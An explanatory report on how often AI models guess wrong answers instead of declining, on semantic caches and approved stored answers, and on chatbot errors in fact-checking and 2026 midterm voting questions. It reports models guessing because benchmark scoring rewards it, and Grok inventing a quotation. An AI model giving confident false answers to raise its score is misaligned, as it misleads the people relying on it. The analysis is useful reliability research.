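Leading models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The figures below come from the company's report on GPT-6.2 and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

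| Model | Guess rate | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, a model with a guess rate of 59% would give about 24 false answers and decline 16 times, while a model with a guess rate of 4% would give one or two false answers and decline 38 times.

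A low rate can also mean that a model has little knowledge and rarely attempts an answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 1%. But guessing less doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy.

Scoring rules may help explain why models guess. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that benchmarks without a penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

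The test covers established facts, so the rates may differ for an assistant that has just searched the news. They also don't show whether a model gives everyone the same guess.

### What the developers ask of their models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to state uncertainty. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, "unconfirmed" is better than any false death toll but worse than a hedged correct one, so the document supports declining only when the evidence is poor.

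Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge what it doesn't know and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message, because deciding how to reply is then more like setting a policy than making a single choice. The constitution applies this mainly to requests that a few people might misuse. It warns that because copies of a model share the same weights, their mistakes are correlated and can add up.

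The same reasoning applies to a disputed fact. If a model's samples split 70 to 30 and each person receives one at random, about 300 people in every thousand get a different answer from the other 700, and neither group learns that the evidence was divided. A reply that reports the split in the evidence gives everyone the same information and remains accurate whichever verdict turns out to be true.

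## Should everyone get one stored answer?

A company can also stop its assistant from giving different answers by sending one stored answer to everyone who asks. A semantic cache does this automatically by storing a reply the model wrote for one user and reusing it when a later question is close enough in meaning. The company can instead store a canonical answer, which people have written or approved. A looser approach is to have the model write a new reply each time from an authoritative page or database, such as an election office's list of deadlines.

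| Design | What everyone shares | Who checks it first | What can still differ between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache | A reply the model wrote for an earlier user | Usually nobody | Which stored reply a question matches |
| Canonical answer | A text that people approved | Editors or fact-checkers | Which approved text a question matches |
| Authoritative page | The evidence | The page's publisher | The wording, and sometimes the verdict |

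Steering leaves the most variation because a model given identical passages can still answer two wordings of a question differently, as happened in the Capital One and University of Maryland experiment.

### How a semantic cache works

Companies use semantic caches mainly to save money and time, and consistency is a side effect. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, describe the first four of these steps, and caches for changing information add the fifth:

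1. The software turns the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the stored question with the most similar embedding and gives the pair a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, such as 0.8.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the stored answer and the model doesn't run. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, and the software stores it with the question.
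5. After a set time, the stored answer expires, and the next person who asks gets a new one.

Someone who asks "What is the capital of Canada?" can get the answer stored for "Which city is Canada's capital?". GPTCache, a program from 2023, made this method popular. It applies one fixed similarity threshold to every question.

The stored answer is still a single random draw, as with the shared seed described earlier. A company could improve the odds that it is correct by generating several answers and storing the majority one. The extra computation per reader would be small, because thousands of people would read the result.

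### When different questions match

Suppose somebody asks, "Was the airport hit in May?" The right answer is yes, because a Houthi missile struck Ben Gurion Airport on 4 May 2025. In June, somebody else asks, "Was the airport hit today?" The two questions share most of their words, so their embeddings may be very close. If their similarity score passes the threshold, the second person gets the stored answer, "Yes, a missile struck the airport," and takes it for news of a new attack.

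*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar but need different answers. A filter can catch some of these pairs by checking that both questions name the same things. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) tested such a filter on 20 deliberately difficult pairs, such as questions about the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. A similarity check alone would have accepted all 20, but the filter blocked 15.

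A filter or a higher threshold doesn't help when the words are identical. "Was the airport hit today?" refers to a different day on Wednesday than it did on Tuesday, but the similarity score is still 1. The software has to store the date with the question or delete the answer before it goes out of date.

A stricter threshold reduces wrong answers but also reduces how often stored answers can be reused. In tests by Xin and Abouelseoud, a loose fixed threshold returned a wrong answer to 11–34% of requests, though a human check found these rates were too high because some test labels were wrong. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested much stricter thresholds. At 0.97, about 5% of requests got a wrong answer in the worst case. Raising the threshold to 0.99 roughly halved that, but it also cut the share of web search questions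 the cache could answer from 23% to under 9%.

A second model can also check each near match. The system in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) runs this check in the background, so the current user doesn't wait for it, but a mistaken approval affects later users. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a check that runs before the user gets the answer. An off-the-shelf model helped only slightly on chat questions and made the cache worse on web searches. Training the model on each kind of question made it consistently useful, except on customer-support messages collected over several years, where the questions had changed too much.

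### What an error guarantee covers

Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, learns a separate threshold for each stored question and promises to keep errors below a limit that the operator sets. Whenever the model runs, the software compares the new answer with the one it could have reused, and records whether they match. From these records it estimates p, the probability that the stored answer matches what the model would write now. If the limit on errors is δ, the software has to run the model with a probability of at least

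[(1 − δ) − p] / (1 − p).

With δ = 1% and p = 95%, this is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. The other 20% of users get the stored answer, which doesn't match for 5% of them, or 1% of all users. If p is 99% or higher, the software can reuse the answer every time. In practice it adds a safety margin, because p is only an estimate.

An error here means a mismatch with the model's own answer. If the model would tell everyone that three people died on the ferry, a cache that repeats "three dead" makes no errors by this definition, even if that count is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of vCache and found that 62–92% of the reused answers were false, because the underlying model was right only 8–38% of the time.

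The formula also implies that vCache would do little to make divided answers agree. Suppose a model calls the airport video fabricated in 66% of its replies and real in 34%, and the stored reply calls it fabricated. A new reply would match the stored one only 66% of the time, so with a 1% limit the software would have to generate a new answer for at least 97% of the people who ask, nearly as many as without a cache. A company that wanted everyone to get the same verdict would need a different rule.

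Caching answers about news is also hard because the questions keep changing. Cui and colleagues tested a method that chose its threshold from the first 10% of a series of questions. When later questions turned to new topics, its errors ended at 11 to 13 times the limit. Their own system keeps checking a sample of the answers it could have reused, and it stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. However, it too measures errors against the model's answers.

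### How long a stored answer stays right

Mansoor and colleagues estimated how quickly web pages change for different kinds of questions. Half of the pages had changed after about 15 hours for news and financial questions, and after about 3 hours for live scores and prices. Their system never stores answers about traffic or weather, which can be out of date within minutes.

The simpler version of their system estimates the probability that an answer has gone stale after a time t as

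P = 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h),

where h is the half-life for that kind of question. The factor of 1.5 reflects the assumption that an answer goes stale faster than a page does. The system reuses an answer only while P is at most 10%, which works out at about 91 minutes for a news question and 18 minutes for a live score.

In the ferry example, an answer stored at 14:50 that reports no deaths could stay in use until 16:21 under the news setting, although the harbour authority announced two deaths at 15:00. Under the live-score setting, it would expire at 15:08. The shorter limit is safer, but each time an answer expires, the model generates a new one, which may contradict the last. Asking websites whether a page has changed would be more precise than a timer, but only 11.3% of the servers that Mansoor and colleagues tried supplied the confirmation their system needed.

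### Thirty minutes with the wrong answer

Suppose 2,000 people a minute ask whether the airport video is real, and the stored answer is a wrong "yes". If the company corrects it after 30 minutes, 60,000 people will have read it. If the model instead wrote a separate answer for each person and 20% were wrong, 12,000 people would have read a wrong answer.

The comparison changes if the stored answer is usually right. The last column of the table shows the average for a company whose stored answers are wrong 5% of the time, perhaps because an editor reads them first.

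| Time until correction | Misinformed by a wrong stored answer | Misinformed by separate answers, 20% of them wrong | Average for stored answers, 5% of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 30 minutes | 60,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 7.3 hours | 876,000 | 175,200 | 43,800 |

The last row uses the median delay that Wack and Warren found for Community Notes. Real traffic would drop well before then, so the totals in that row are too high.

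A stored answer that starts out wrong can still misinform fewer people than separate answers would. If people keep asking for three hours and 20% of separate answers are wrong, separate answers misinform 72,000 of the 360,000 who ask, compared with 60,000 for the stored answer that was wrong for its first 30 minutes. At that error rate, the stored answer misinforms fewer people whenever the company corrects it within the first fifth of the period. This assumes that separate answers don't improve over time, although Grok's did once it could cite the Community Note.

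Checking an answer first also takes time. If an editor needs 30 minutes to approve an answer and the assistant says "unconfirmed" until then, 12,000 people avoid a false answer but 48,000 miss a true one.

### Correcting one text or many

An editor can read one stored answer in a minute, but nobody can read 60,000 different ones. If the stored answer is wrong, the company can withdraw it for everyone at once. It also has records of who received the answer, so it could add a correction to those conversations. With separate answers, the company would first have to work out which 12,000 people had read something false.

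Outsiders who want to correct separately written answers can only publish better evidence and hope that the assistant uses it. Full Fact tested how well this works in a trial it reported in August 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its fact checks were published and six afterwards, counting a mistake shared by several models as one error. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had described a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but all three got it right after the fact check appeared. After the fact check of an AI-made image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model changed to the correct answer, while two other Gemini models still described the picture as real.

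Grok's answers about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, show why publishing a correction does not reliably fix a chatbot's errors. Grok first invented a quotation from him. After the fact check, its answers left out the quotation but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. An editor correcting a stored answer would not have added a new error, or could at least have noticed it.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that when it checked the same claims later, the Gemini website "consistently debunked" them. OpenAI also said that the developer interface differs from the ordinary ChatGPT and that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Some of the changes between the two rounds could also have come from run-to-run variation.

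### Giving the model better evidence

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study suggesting that models do much better when they receive the right evidence. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict how the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which weights the six ratings equally and has a maximum of 1.

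Without outside evidence, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful sources. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

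The summaries came from the same fact checks whose ratings the models had to predict, so the models were mostly repeating an answer that professionals had already worked out. The study is therefore good evidence that an assistant can be steered to an approved answer once one exists. It gives much less reason to expect success in the first hours of an event, when there is nothing to put in the database. According to the Stanford article, performance on breaking news could be worse.

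### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

Questions about how to vote should suit approved answers well, because each has one right answer that an official publishes and that seldom changes during a campaign. But assistants made many mistakes before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions.

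In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave inaccurate or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

Part of the test may not reflect what ordinary users saw. According to McQue's (2026) NPR article, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

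The companies had arranged for better evidence, but they used it differently. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan for ChatGPT to display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when people ask about it. Anthropic put a banner linking to a Democracy Works site next to Claude's answers, according to Tech Policy Press. The banner lets people check an answer, but the model still generates the answer. ChatGPT's lower error rate fits the idea that putting the data into the answer works better, but the two products differ in many other ways.

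Claude's main problem probably wasn't a failure to search the web. Anthropic reports that in its own midterm test, two Claude models searched for 92% and 95% of the questions. If Claude behaved similarly in the nonprofit's test, it made most of its errors after searching.

Approved data also helps only with the questions it covers. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that the partnerships with trusted sources did not prevent significant errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI's description of the Democracy Works data mentions registration, polling places and other logistics, so the data may not have covered lists of candidates. Many of the errors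 came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

### Too few approved answers

Most questions about breaking news have no approved answer until somebody writes one, and chatbots may be reducing the number of people who do. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on how Community Notes changed after people could ask Grok for fact checks on X. Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project how the program would have developed without it. In the next three months, the numbers of contributors, note requests, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection.

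A projection from three months of data cannot rule out other causes, and Indicator had already found that Community Notes was declining gently. Still, the explanation is plausible, since someone who gets a reply from Grok in a minute has less reason to request a note and wait hours for it. If enough people stop requesting notes, Grok loses a source that helped correct its replies about the airport.

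AI programs now write some of the notes. Their share of the notes that raters judged helpful enough to display rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. People still rate these notes, but if the programs draw on the same web pages as Grok, the notes are a less independent check on its answers.

Approved answers are especially scarce for claims that are true. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok judged about as many posts true as false, which suggests that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Community Notes cannot supply answers confirming the accurate posts, because X's rules allow it to display only notes that label a post potentially misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them.

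Professional fact-checkers also rate few claims true. Across 39 organisations, the share was only 8%, and fact-checkers usually choose suspicious claims to check. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception, with 73.7% of its checks rated true.

An assistant that relied on existing fact checks would therefore have many "false" verdicts and few "true" ones. Someone who asked about the genuine footage of the bombed school in Minab might get no approved answer, or get one that debunked a similar video.

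### When everyone shares the same source

Research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, gives another reason for caution. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, the firms can hire worse candidates on average when both use it. Two separate rankings contain more information than one, and the second firm loses that benefit if its list has the same mistakes as the first firm's.

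Unlike firms competing to hire the same person, news readers can all believe the same true fact, so they all gain if their shared source is right. But as in the hiring argument, each company may have a good reason to choose the most reliable source, and if they all choose it, a reader can no longer catch its mistakes by asking a different assistant.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, which they call outcome homogenization. It occurs when the same people get a bad result from every system they encounter. The measure is the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two assistants are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If both are actually wrong on 6%, the ratio is 6. In their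 experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenization, while building them on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

Language models already share many errors, even without a common cache. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

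Full Fact's list shows the same problem with recent news. In 12 of the 33 cases before publication, models from at least two companies made the same mistake. For example, Grok and a Gemini model both described a video of Spanish football fans as a protest in Albania. The list includes only claims that at least one model got wrong, so the share for all claims would be lower.

A shared authoritative source could make errors rarer but strengthen this correlation. According to Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Google also planned to use Democracy Works data in the midterms, alongside official data from state and local governments. If Democracy Works had listed the wrong registration deadline for Michigan, voters could have seen the same wrong date through ChatGPT, Gemini and the link next to Claude's answers. The state's own website would still have been an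 independent check for voters who consulted it.

### Who decides what the answer says

The death toll from a ferry accident is a fairly easy case for a single stored answer, because a harbour authority can announce it and few people will dispute it. In a war, opposing governments may give different death tolls for the same strike or blame each other for it, and a company that approves one version for millions of readers takes a side.

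Leaving the decision to respected sources doesn't fully solve this. In the Stanford study, nearly 99% of the sources that search-enabled models cited were generally credible according to NewsGuard, but the mix leaned left politically, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers could not tell whether the models, their search systems or the available sources caused this. People who distrust those outlets would probably distrust even an accurate canonical answer based on them. Community Notes leaves the decision to volunteers who rate each other's notes, which spreads the power more widely but usually takes hours.

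A single stored answer can also describe the disagreement without settling it. It might say that, as of 11:00, one government has reported 40 deaths, the other has denied the strike, and no independent group has confirmed either account. Someone still has to decide which claims to include and when the evidence is strong enough to replace them with a verdict. If the company publishes each version with its time, sources and approver's name, outsiders can at least see and challenge those decisions.

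### Place, language and conversation

One answer cannot serve everyone when the right answer depends on who is asking. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that American voting rules differ between states, counties and even precincts. Two people who both type "When is the registration deadline?" may therefore need different dates. Similarly, if an evacuation order covers only one side of a river, people on opposite sides need different answers about whether to leave.

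Earlier messages in a conversation cause a similar problem. "Was it hit?" may refer to an airport in one chat and a school in another. Xin and Abouelseoud cite a study by Atalar and colleagues, which found that similarity between questions poorly predicted whether a stored reply would suit a new conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, similarity scored 0.62–0.74, while a model trained on examples of good and bad reuse scored 0.75–0.89.

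An approved text also helps only people who can read it. In the midterm test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A model could translate an approved English answer, but somebody would have to check the translation, and every correction would have to be made in all the languages at once.

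A company can prevent many of these mismatches by reusing an answer only when the question, place, date and language all match. But each added condition means more stored answers, each used by fewer people. With 50 states and two languages, the company would have to check and correct 100 answers instead of one, and 2,000 questions a minute would average only 20 per answer.
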